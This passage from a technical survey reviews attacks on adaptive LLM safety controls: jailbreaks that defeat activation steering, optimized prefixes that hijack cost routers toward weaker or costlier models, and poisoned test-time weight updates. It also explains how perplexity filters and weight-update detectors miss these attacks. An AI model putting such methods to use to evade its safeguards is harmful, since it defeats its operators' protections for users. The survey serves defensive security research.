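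HyperSteer and Doc-to-LoRA also generate the control signal from text. HyperSteer produces a whole steering vector, and Doc-to-LoRA produces an adapter. An attacker who misleads CAST can only turn on or off a vector that the developer has already examined. An attacker who misled HyperSteer or Doc-to-LoRA might get it to produce a vector or adapter that nobody had examined, which could change the model in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount.

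PID steering is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold, say, a furnace at a set temperature. Like them, it uses feedback, which runs from layer to layer while the model processes a prompt. It carries no state from one turn of a conversation to the next, so an attacker cannot build up an error in the feedback over several messages, as they could with a running average.

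### Ready-made jailbreaks and reworded requests

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer with seven established jailbreak methods on three open models. They measured the defense success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. AdaSteer raised the average rate from 38% to 92% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 41% to 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 30% to 86% on Gemma 2 9B. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The exception was Gemma 2 against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. In that case the rate fell from 90% to 86%, which may be chance.

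These percentages vary widely between papers. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B without steering refused 92% of prompts that used AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, while Sheng and colleagues found that it refused 25%, even though both teams used GPT-4o as the judge and had the model choose its most likely token at every step. Comparisons between methods within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons across papers.

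*PatchBench* provides such a comparison, and its researchers designed none of the four methods they tested. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, a language model then wrote 19 variants, including paraphrases, translations, and versions with spelling mistakes or altered punctuation. It also wrote ten benign prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure or key words. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, then, after the slash, the percentage of benign prompts that it did not refuse.

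| Control | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

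Every adaptive control made the model refuse far more of the harmful prompts than it did without steering. But on Gemma 3 4B, 34% of the harmful prompts still got past AlphaSteer, compared with 13% for the fixed vector. The same gap appears on Mistral 7B but nearly vanishes on the other two models. These results are consistent with some rewordings reducing AlphaSteer's correction, since rewording a prompt can't reduce a fixed vector. Differences in tuning could also contribute, and AdaSteer matched the fixed vector on Gemma and Llama. With the fixed vector, however, Gemma also refused more than 70% of the benign prompts.

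Nobody optimized these rewordings to defeat a control, so they show what ordinary variation can do, but not how much further a determined attacker could get. With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B refused about a quarter of the benign prompts, mostly those that kept the structure of a harmful request but swapped in a harmless subject. An attacker who could impose that structure on other people's requests might therefore cause over-refusal without using any alarming words.

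### How much margin AlphaSteer has

Sheng and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer on FlipAttack, a family of jailbreaks that disguise a request by flipping its characters or words. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the prompts in three of the variants. At the team's usual steering strength for this model, $\lambda = 0.5$, it refused 99%, 84% and 100% of them. At 0.4, it refused only 2%, 0% and 15%.

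This margin is narrow for a control whose strength depends on the text. AlphaSteer's correction is proportional to $\lambda$ and to $Ph$, the part of the activation that benign prompts do not use. If an attacker could reword a FlipAttack prompt so that $Ph$ shrank by 20% at every steered layer, the correction would weaken as much as if $\lambda$ were lowered from 0.5 to 0.4. The experiment changed $\lambda$ and not the text, so it does not show that such a rewording exists, only that one could defeat the control without halving the correction. Raising $\lambda$ would widen the margin, but it could also affect benign prompts that still have a small component outside the benign directions.

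### An attack optimized against AlphaSteer

In a more demanding test, the attacker searches for text that works despite the control. Sheng and colleagues ran GCG for 200 steps against Llama 3.1 8B without steering, with a fixed refusal vector, and with AlphaSteer. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose token changes that make a compliant reply more likely. The attack was white-box, with full access to the steering method.

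| System | Refused, ready-made GCG prompts | Refused, after 200 steps against the system itself | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% | 1.78 |

The fixed vector appeared perfect until the attacker optimized against it. Its success rate then fell by about 20 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for AlphaSteer. This is good evidence that depending on the prompt does not by itself make a control easier to defeat. Sheng and colleagues attribute the result to AlphaSteer's more complex geometry, which makes the attacker's search converge more slowly.

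Slow convergence could also mean that the search stopped too soon. The final loss measures how unlikely the desired reply still was. If it is the usual average per token, a typical token of that reply had a probability of about 28% without steering, 21% with the fixed vector and 17% with AlphaSteer. The gap between the last two is modest, and more steps might close it. Two hundred steps is also not especially many, since Mitra ran GCG for 512 in the experiments with the faulty evaluation code.

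If a single optimizer fails to find an attack, one may still exist. GCG changes individual tokens, whereas a person might reframe the whole request. Sheng and colleagues describe no separate objective for shrinking $Ph$, although a search that makes the target reply more likely could shrink it indirectly. They report refusals and losses but not the size of the correction during the attack, so it is unclear whether the 4.5% of attempts that succeeded worked by weakening the control. A convincing test would record the correction, run for longer, restart the search from different points and add other kinds of attacker. *CounterSteer* (2026), on a steering defense against indirect prompt injection, comes closer by testing a series of increasingly strong attackers.

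*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a successful steering attack on AdaSteer. Steering attacks change the model's activations directly, so this result is little evidence of what a user can do with text alone.

### Tampering with the data behind a vector

An attacker might instead corrupt the examples a developer uses to build the control. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their fitting step to produce the reverse of the refusal vector, which would make jailbreaks easier. Such an attacker would need access to the developer's code, or to the datasets the developer downloads, before deployment. The damage would affect every user, and the attacker would not need to send a prompt after deployment.

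A few bad examples would influence some methods more than others. AlphaSteer learns its benign directions from about 14,000 prompts and its response to harmful prompts from 2,000. Removing all the mathematics prompts from the benign set lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks by at most four percentage points across three models. This suggests that the benign directions do not depend heavily on a small group of examples. But removing data is a gentler test than adding data designed to mislead, and the refusal vector comes from only 720 prompts. Bad examples could also corrupt fixed vectors, since developers build those from examples too, so this weakness does not come from adapting to the prompt.

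### How one prefix redirects a router

A cost router sends a query to the strong, expensive model if the query's difficulty score reaches a threshold. Shafran and colleagues put a short string of tokens in front of the query, so that the router scored the combined text. They found the string by repeatedly replacing tokens and keeping the changes that raised the score.

In the most practical version, the search raises the score of the string alone, without a query, and the attacker then puts the same string in front of every query. For some routers, adding a query after the string often lowered the score, but in most cases the search had raised it enough to keep the combined text above the threshold.

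Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers. One compares the query with earlier queries, one represents queries and models as vectors and predicts how well they match (matrix factorization), one is a small text classifier, and one is a language model that rates difficulty from 1 to 5. They set each router's threshold to send about half of ordinary queries to the strong model. They then found ten strings of ten tokens for each router and tried them on open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics.

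In the white-box tests, the strings redirected 73% to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, with an average of 93.9%. No query moved from the strong model to the weak one. For the slowest router, finding a string took about half an hour on a machine with one graphics processor.

Random tokens did surprisingly well in some cases. They redirected 97% of the open-ended questions bound for the weak model when used against the router that compares queries, but only 14% of the multiple-choice ones when used against the small classifier. Some routers thus gave higher scores to almost any strange text, while attacks on others needed the search. Plain instructions to treat a query as difficult could backfire. On the mathematics problems, every such instruction the team tried made the matrix-factorization router switch all the queries it had assigned to the strong model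 over to the weak one.

The black-box attack used strings found on one open-source router against another. It redirected 70.2% of eligible queries on average, and lengthening the strings to 50 tokens raised this to 84.2%. Success depended heavily on the pair of routers, ranging from 16% to 82% for multiple-choice questions. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can therefore expect to succeed often, but can't know in advance whether a particular string will work.

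The strings had little effect on the quality of answers to open-ended questions, where scores stayed close to 8.4 out of 10. Scores in mathematics rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the stronger model now answered. That is higher than the 57% that Shafran and colleagues report for the strong model itself, so rerouting may not explain the whole rise. The language models could work around the noise that misled the routers. Some answers began with a remark about jumbled characters before addressing the question.

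### Commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues then tried the 40 strings from their open-source routers on commercial services whose workings they could not see. They ran these tests around November 2024, so the results may not apply to the current products.

Unify was the most vulnerable. The team configured it to send 49% of 72 open-ended questions to GPT-4o and the rest to a cheaper model, Mixtral 8x7B. Adding the strings redirected 79% to 91% of the Mixtral questions to GPT-4o, depending on which open-source router the strings came from, and multiplied the total cost by about 1.7.

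NotDiamond was harder to manipulate. It already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, and the strings redirected 15% to 21% of the rest. With a different strong model, the initial split was nearly even, but the strings still redirected only 13% to 16%, so the high initial share sent to the expensive model does not explain the router's resistance.

OpenRouter sent 96% of the original questions to Llama 3 70B. Nine of the 40 strings moved all of these to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, while others had no effect. Shafran and colleagues could not explain the difference, because OpenRouter had published little about how its router worked. Nine working strings are enough for an attacker, who needs only one and can try all 40 for little money. The researchers left a fourth service, Martian, out of the evaluation because it appeared to ignore the list of models they supplied.

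In these controlled experiments, researchers ran their own queries on real products. The results show that strangers could have manipulated the routers, but not that any had done so.

### From a cheaper model to a harmful answer

Sending a query to the wrong model becomes a safety problem if that model is easier to jailbreak. *RerouteGuard* measures this risk using the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Its 250 harmful prompts consist of 50 direct requests and four jailbroken versions of each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

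With the matrix-factorization router, a gray-box attacker who could see the router's scores raised the share of prompts sent to Mixtral from 50% to 96.2%. Harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. A simple calculation shows how much of this comes from the routing. If a share $w$ of the prompts goes to Mixtral, and the attacker's string leaves both models as willing to answer as before, the expected rate of harmful answers is

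$$0.76\,w + 0.104\,(1 - w)$$

For $w = 0.962$, this gives 73.5%, almost exactly the measured rate. The formula also comes within two percentage points of the measured rates for gray-box attacks on the small classifier and on the router that compares queries. The strings evidently did damage by changing which model answered, and had little effect on the models themselves. The recorded routing choices make clear that this is an attack on the control.

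The attack was much less effective on the other routers. Against the small classifier, it raised the rate of harmful answers only from 45.2% to 52.4%. Against the language-model router, it slightly increased the share of prompts sent to GPT-4o. Shafran and colleagues had similar trouble sending ordinary queries to the weak model, as their strings often pushed the language-model router toward the strong one. *RerouteGuard* plausibly suggests that this happens because odd tokens make a query look more complex. This tendency helps attackers who want to run up costs but hinders those who want the weaker model.

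Readable text can partly overcome it. In another attack, GPT-4o analyzed a set of queries and wrote an ordinary-looking prefix with similar features. Harmful answers from the system with the language-model router rose from 40.4% to 50.8%. *RerouteGuard* calls this attack "box-free", meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the router. But the researchers used the four target routers to select the queries for GPT-4o, so the results may overstate what an attacker without access to those routers could do.

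Even before anyone attacked the router, more than 40% of the harmful prompts succeeded, because it sent half of them to a model with weak safeguards. An operator could prevent most of the harm by choosing a cheap model that refuses about as reliably as the expensive one. An attacker could still raise costs or lower quality, but would gain little by rerouting a harmful request.

### Filters that examine the query first

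The optimized strings look like gibberish, so an obvious defense is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Shafran and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold could catch 97% of the altered mathematics queries aimed at one router, with 3% false alarms. They then changed the search to also keep the string's perplexity near that of normal queries. With one of the new strings, the same threshold caught none of the altered queries. Keeping perplexity near normal weakened the attack in some cases, for instance from 90% to 59% on multiple-choice questions for the same router, but barely weakened it in others.

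They also suggest watching for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often, and giving those users their own thresholds. This would detect an attack by its effect on routing, whatever the text. But it would also penalize people who ask difficult questions, and an attacker could avoid it by spreading queries over many accounts. Since the thresholds would depend on past queries, the router would become a stateful control.

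The RerouteGuard detector learns the difference between normal and altered queries from examples. It compares each new query with four normal ones, predicts whether each pair belongs to the same category, and blocks the query if most of the pairs don't match. On attacks like those in its training data, it reduced the success rate from 86–100% to zero. It took 0.009 seconds per query and correctly classified 96% of genuinely difficult queries, so it would have blocked about one in 25 of them by mistake. The altered queries in the test used new strings, but these came from the same three attack methods as the training strings, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would handle new kinds of attack.

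*RerouteGuard* reports tests of its detector against attackers who knew about the defense. A gray-box attacker who could see the detector's output never succeeded. A white-box attacker who could also use its gradients succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, compared with between 86% and 99% without the detector. The detector therefore stops most white-box attacks, but far fewer than the gray-box result alone suggests.

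The zero success rate for gray-box attackers is especially uncertain because, according to the published formula, their search used the detector's score for the string alone, whereas in use the detector examines the string and the query together. The white-box formula does use the combined text, but as printed it rewards strings that the detector classifies as adversarial. This may be a notation error, but if the code did the same, a correctly designed attack could succeed more than 32% of the time.

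### Why routers are easier to hijack

Experiments by two teams clearly show that attackers can hijack routers on both open-source and commercial systems. The results for adaptive steering are fewer and more mixed. On two of four models, ordinary rewordings got past AlphaSteer more often than they got past a fixed vector, but AlphaSteer withstood the one optimized attack tested better.

The difference is partly due to what the attacker has to achieve. An attacker can redirect a router by leaving the query intact and adding text that the answering model will largely ignore. The small classifier that chooses the model can respond to this text very differently from the model that answers. A steering control uses activations from the same model that must understand the request, so it is harder to mislead the control without also misleading the model.

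Knowing that a system is a router is therefore not enough to judge how vulnerable it is. Anthropic's safeguard on Claude Fable 5 also chooses between models, but an attacker who wants a dangerous answer from the stronger model has to disguise the request, as with a steering gate. An attacker who only wants to trigger the downgrade has a task closer to redirecting a cost router.

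## Experiments on models that update their weights during a conversation

Unlike steering and routing, test-time training changes a model's weights. It uses text that a user may have written, so a hostile message can alter the model that answers it. Two teams tested this on open models in 2026. Antonelli and colleagues used a system that restores the original weights after every answer. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, simulated a chat service that keeps the changes until the conversation ends.

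### One update, step by step

Feng and colleagues built their service on TLM, an update rule that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, designed to help models with unfamiliar subjects. After answering a message, the service measures how poorly the model predicted the message itself. For a message with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

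If the model gave a typical token a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3. Familiar text has a lower loss.

TLM skips messages whose loss is below a threshold, because the model would learn little from them, and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. For each remaining message, it computes how a small change to each adapter weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers it. The model answers the next message with the changed adapter. The adapter is thus the stored state $s_t$, and the gradient step is the update rule $U$.

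Training on a question can change the answer because the same adapter weights affect both. After a step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the adapter weights. The change is positive when a step that makes the question more likely also makes the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues found it positive in 98.75% of 400 batches of specialist questions and their answers. On Llama 3 8B, their updates raised scores in geography, agriculture, medicine and finance by between 31% and 88%, measured by overlap with reference answers.

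These gains explain why a provider might want such updates. But the formula holds for any answer, including a refusal. Training on a harmful question could make both a refusal and a harmful reply more likely, and we cannot tell from the formula which would gain more.

Some newer models learn during pretraining how to update part of their weights as they process text. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) treats research on these models as separate from research on adapter updates, and neither attack study tested them.

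### When the weights reset after each answer

Antonelli and colleagues tested three threat models, which differ in what the model trains on before it answers. In the self-supervised setting, it trains only on the user's prompt. In the few-shot setting, the attacker supplies five example pairs, each consisting of a harmful request and the first 10 to 20 tokens of a reply that agrees to it. The examples do not include the request the attacker wants answered. In the generation-phase setting, the model trains on the opening of a reply that agrees to the request it is about to answer. The openings used in the last two settings promise harmful instructions but do not contain any.

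The table shows ASR@10 on 50 harmful requests when the updates changed only an adapter. The team tried one, two, five and ten training steps, and each entry uses the number of steps that was most successful for that model.

| Model | No update | Prompt only | Five example pairs | Opening of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
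| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Average | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

The rise from 4% to 17% overstates the effect because it uses the best number of steps for each model. With the same number for every model, the average was 13% after one step and only 6% after ten. Gemma's rate never rose above its rate without updates, and the rates for the two largest models barely changed. But the team used plain harmful requests that were not written to exploit the update, so a skilled attacker might do better.

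The other two averages hardly depend on this choice, and were 95% and 89% with five steps for every model. Antonelli and colleagues also gave the models the five example pairs as earlier turns of a conversation, without updating any weights. The average ASR@10 was then 10.9%, and five of the seven models refused every time. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from training on the examples.

Training on a single pair was often enough for the attack to work. After five steps on one pair, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 98% on Llama 3 8B, but only 48% on Gemma 7B. The effect also carried over to other subjects. When the team trained four models on examples from one category, such as cybercrime or harassment, and tested them on others, ASR@10 exceeded 85% in almost every combination. These runs updated all of the weights, not just an adapter.

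The effect on harmless requests was less consistent. After five steps on the example pairs, Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on these requests fell from 13% to below 1%, but Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 58%, even though it answered most harmful requests. The judge may have wrongly counted some broken replies as refusals. If the rise is real, attackers could also use updates to make a model refuse harmless requests.

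The attacks with the highest success rates require a service that trains on text the attacker supplies as model answers. Ordinary chat services do not do this. Some test-time training methods retrieve their training examples from a document collection, so an attacker who could plant documents there might be able to supply training text indirectly. Antonelli and colleagues mention retrieval as a possible route but did not test it.

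### Larger models and a commercial service

The attack needed more training steps on Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B than on the smaller models. Between one and five steps on the example pairs, ASR@10 rose from 10% to 94% for Llama and from 0% to 78% for Qwen. The team had tuned the training settings on the smaller models to make the generation-phase attack succeed, then adapted them for these two without tuning them again. A provider would choose settings that make the model more useful, so attacks on a real service may succeed less often.

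When Antonelli and colleagues ran these tests, no company offered test-time training as a dedicated service, so they used Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune models and choose the main training settings. Against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the attack reached an ASR@10 of 86% after five training steps on the example pairs and 100% after ten. Training on the opening of the answer gave 88% after five steps and 98% after ten. The attack cost less than two dollars. Training on the prompt alone never succeeded, nor did any attack with fewer than five steps.

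More training did not always help the attacker. Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 on Tinker fell from 56% after five steps on the example pairs to 2% after ten. The longer training may have broken the model's answers, which the team then counted as safe.

### Broken answers that looked like jailbreaks

After the updates, some models wrote only a promise to help. Others repeated a phrase for hundreds of words or returned an attack template with its blanks unfilled. Such replies often begin with the agreeable opening the model has just learned, so a judge looking for signs of compliance can mistake them for harmful answers.

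To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken replies to 300 that people had already labeled. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, classified all 50 as unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91% on the original set to 78% on the enlarged one. The size of the drop depends on the share of broken replies, which was one in seven here, so the error in another experiment could be larger or smaller.

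Simple rules that checked for repetition, echoed prompts and similar faults caught 45 of the 50. The other five were well-formatted replies with unfilled blanks. A second language model, which judged only whether a reply had real content, caught all 50 but also rejected some harmful replies that the test set had cut off mid-sentence. After the researchers told it that some replies would be cut off, its accuracy on the enlarged set rose to 92.3%. In the final results, a reply counted as a successful attack only if one judge found it unsafe and the other found it valid.

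### When the weights persist through the conversation

Feng and colleagues give their attacker much less access. The attacker can only send messages, and knows that the service adapts during a conversation but not how. The model answers each message and then trains only on that message, not on its own reply. Each new conversation starts with a fresh adapter, so the attacker cannot affect other users.

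For each of 100 harmful requests, another language model wrote a stream of 12 messages in advance. The first was harmless, later ones moved gradually toward the request, and the twelfth was the request itself. The service updated its adapter after each of the first 11 messages but never trained on the twelfth, so any effect of the updates on the final answer came from the earlier messages.

The researchers ran every stream twice, once with updates on and once with them off, keeping the user's messages and all other settings identical. Escalating conversations can jailbreak a model without any change to its weights, and the runs with updates off measure how often this happens. The model wrote its own replies in each run, so the two conversations could diverge, and the comparison includes any effect the updates had on earlier replies.

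In one pair of runs, the final message was a request for Qwen3 8B to write a series of posts claiming to prove that global warming is a hoax. The model declined when weight updates were off and offered a balanced account of the science. With updates on, it wrote the posts and added a note that they were not meant to be accurate.

A judge model scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. ASR@1 uses one answer, with the model choosing its most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). The researchers also sampled ten more answers to the final message. Each cell shows the success rate with updates off, then on.

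| Model | ASR@1, greedy | Average sampled answer | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 72% | 51% → 69% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% → 63% | 48% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% → 31% | 14% → 28% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% → 23% | 14% → 22% | 19% → 43% |
| Average gain, in points | 13.00 | 13.5 | 22.25 |

With only 100 requests, chance could explain part of any single gain, but all 12 comparisons show a gain. The gain in ASR@10 is larger because the attacker gets ten tries. The rate of harmful answers rose by about as much for a single sampled answer as for the greedy answer.

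Misjudged replies probably do not explain the result. The judge's scores matched human labels on 96% of 200 replies, and all eight errors were benign replies scored as harmful. Such errors would inflate the gain only if they were more common when updates were on.

The service's filter did little to stop the attack. At the threshold Hu and colleagues recommend, a loss of 3, the service skipped at most 2% of the attack messages for any model, and success rates stayed within four percentage points of those at a threshold of zero.

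### Testing which text does the damage

Feng and colleagues tested whether any update would weaken a model's refusals, regardless of the training text. They let the model read and answer the original attack messages but trained the adapter on other text. The table shows the average change across the four models, in percentage points, relative to runs without updates.

| Text used for the updates | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
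|---|---|---|
| The attack messages | +13.00 | +22.25 |
| Harmful messages on a different topic | +0.25 | +4.50 |
| Harmless messages on the same topic | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | −2.50 | −0.25 |

This is strong evidence that the attacker's choice of text matters and that updating alone does not cause the gain. Some results differ from the averages. For example, harmless messages on the same topic raised Llama's ASR@10 by 10 points, about a third of the gain from the attack messages. But no model showed the full effect from text that was only harmful or only on topic.

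The updates could affect the final answer directly, by changing the adapter that produces it, and indirectly, by making earlier replies more compliant and so leaving the model a more permissive conversation to continue. To separate these effects, Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B with the conversation from one run and the adapter from another. Each cell gives ASR@1, then ASR@10.

| Conversation before the final request | Original adapter | Adapter after 11 updates |
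|---|---|---|
| From the run without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the run with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

In the bottom row, where the whole conversation was deleted and only the adapter could have an effect, the updates raised ASR@10 from 5% to 35%. When the conversation was present, more of the rise came through the altered replies. The original adapter's ASR@10 rose from 67% to 80% when it was given the altered conversation, while the updated adapter reached only 71% with the original conversation. Restoring the weights just before a dangerous request would therefore leave much of the rise in place, at least on this model, so the service would also have to discard the earlier replies.

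Changing the order of the messages also helps separate the two channels. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the first 11 messages, average ASR@10 without updates fell from 44% to 27%, presumably because the conversation no longer led smoothly to the request. The gain from updates fell much less, from 22 points to 19. Gradual escalation seems to work mainly through the conversation. The adapter can learn from the same messages in almost any order, although reversing them reduced the gain to between 3 and 15 points.

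Sending the final request 12 times changed ASR@10 by at most two points on three models, but raised it from 4% to 26% on Llama. Training on a harmful request does not reliably make a model answer it, which fits the small effect that Antonelli and colleagues found when models trained only on the prompt.

### Attacks that gained nothing from the updates

Feng and colleagues repeated the on-off comparison with two other multi-turn attacks that avoid openly harmful messages until the end. An analogy-based attack asks for something harmless, has the model translate its reply into other harmless subjects, and introduces the harmful subject only in the fifth message. Updates changed its ASR@10 by 0 to 4 points on three models and lowered it from 64% to 48% on Gemma. ActorBreaker works toward its target by asking innocent-looking questions about a related person or thing. Updates changed its results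 by at most 2.5 points across all models and measures.

In the analogy-based attack, the model seems to have learned little beyond the repeated translation instruction. Its loss on the attack's messages fell from 3.1–3.9 at the second update to 1.5–2.0 at the fourth. Both attacks also allowed only four updates, compared with 11 in the escalating streams, so shorter training may partly explain their failure to gain. Feng and colleagues did not test longer versions.

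These results also qualify the main finding. An attacker can choose the best available method, so the success rate of the strongest attack matters more than the gain for any one attack. On the same 100 requests, the analogy-based attack without updates reached an ASR@10 of 49% on Llama and 64% on Gemma, while the escalating attack with updates reached 51% and 43%. The success rate of the stronger of these two attacks was therefore only 2 points higher with updates on Llama, and 21 points lower on Gemma. On the two Qwen models, it was 18 and 16 points higher with updates.

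### Checking the weights

One way to defend such a service is to examine what an update has done to the model. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each with the start of a compliant reply. It measures the model's perplexity on each reply before and after the update. Let $D_i$ be the fall in perplexity on reply $i$. The detector's score is

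$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of the } D_i}$$

A high score $d$ means that harmful replies as a group have become more likely, and the provider flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set for that model. In tests on four models, the detector caught every held-out few-shot attack and flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the private set could probably evade it.

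Feng and colleagues applied the detector to Qwen3 8B, comparing the weights at the start of each conversation with those just before the final request. At the published threshold of 0.77, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack conversations, including the 73 that succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold on persistent sessions did not help.

They also scored each update separately and took the highest score in the conversation. At the published threshold, this version flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations. It again caught none of the attacks when the threshold was high enough to avoid most false alarms.

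Few-shot training teaches the model to agree to many kinds of harmful requests, so perplexity falls across the whole private set. The persistent attack, by contrast, mostly affects the request that its messages lead up to. Without any conversation history, an adapter from one such attack gave an ASR@1 of 8% on that attack's request but only 2.1% on the other 99 requests.

The formula gives such a narrow change too low a score. If perplexity falls by $M$ on one reply and stays the same on the other 99, the mean fall is $M/100$ and the standard deviation is $M/10$, so $d = 0.1$ however large $M$ is. In the real attacks, perplexity also shifted on other replies, but too unevenly for the score to reach the threshold.

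### Screening the text before the update

The alternative is to examine each message before the model trains on it. Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the classifier labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a provider can choose whether to treat controversial text as unsafe. Feng and colleagues ended a conversation at the first message labeled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at message 6.56.

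| Test | Perplexity detector | Message screening |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot attacks, weights reset after each answer | Caught all held-out attacks | Not tested |
| Escalating attacks, weights persist | Caught 0 of 100 | Caught 100 of 100 |
| False alarms in ordinary conversations | 0 of 400 | Not tested |

Screening probably succeeded because the messages that taught the model to comply were openly harmful. Each stream also gave the classifier up to 11 chances to flag the attack, which matters because it misclassifies some individual prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 82.0% of harmful prompts and 91.2% of benign ones.

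The same repetition makes false alarms more likely for honest users. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, about 10% of harmless 11-message conversations would contain at least one false alarm. At 5%, the share would be 43%. *PGuard* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard stopped more than 5% of ordinary benign queries when controversial text was counted as unsafe. Feng and colleagues' rule should cause fewer false alarms. They had 400 ordinary conversations from their tests of the perplexity detector, but report no screening results for them.

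A false alarm would inconvenience users less if the service skipped the update and let the conversation continue. But the service would then keep the weight updates from earlier messages, typically five or six before the first alarm, and the rest of the conversation could still work as an ordinary jailbreak. Feng and colleagues did not test this milder response.

Feng and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the screening. Their screen scores messages one at a time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that this approach misses intent split across several turns. To evade the screen and still benefit from the updates, an attacker would need messages that look harmless but teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The harmless-looking streams tested so far taught the model little of use to an attacker, but nobody had optimized them for this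 purpose. Such messages may exist. In earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning, which Feng and colleagues cite, benign examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones substantially increased harmful compliance.

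## Experiments on updates shared by many users

If a provider adapts one model to everyone's inputs, instead of giving each conversation its own weights, an attacker can change the answers other people get. Researchers first demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2023. Tests on language models that learn from a mixed stream of questions came in 2026, and their results are harder to interpret.

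### How one image can change another's label

A classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes on foggy ones. Test-time adaptation reduces these mistakes by adjusting the model to the images it receives, without needing their correct labels. Many methods start with the batch normalization layers, which put the model's internal values on a common scale. For an internal value $z$, such a layer computes

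$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. An ordinary classifier uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training data. An adaptive one recomputes them from the current batch, which may contain images from many users.

In an invented example, 190 ordinary images have values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 10 images with a value of 10. The batch's mean rises to 0.5 and its standard deviation to about 2.4. An ordinary image with a value of 1 is now normalized to about 0.2 instead of 1, even though nobody altered it. Enough such changes in what the later layers receive can flip the image's label. This attack needs no stored state, because the attacker's images and the victim's belong to the same context $c_t$.

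Some methods also update weights. TENT adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many labels and low when one label dominates. Reducing it makes the model more confident in whatever it already tends to predict, right or wrong. The new weights carry over to the next batch, so TENT is a stateful control.

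### Ten images in a batch of 200

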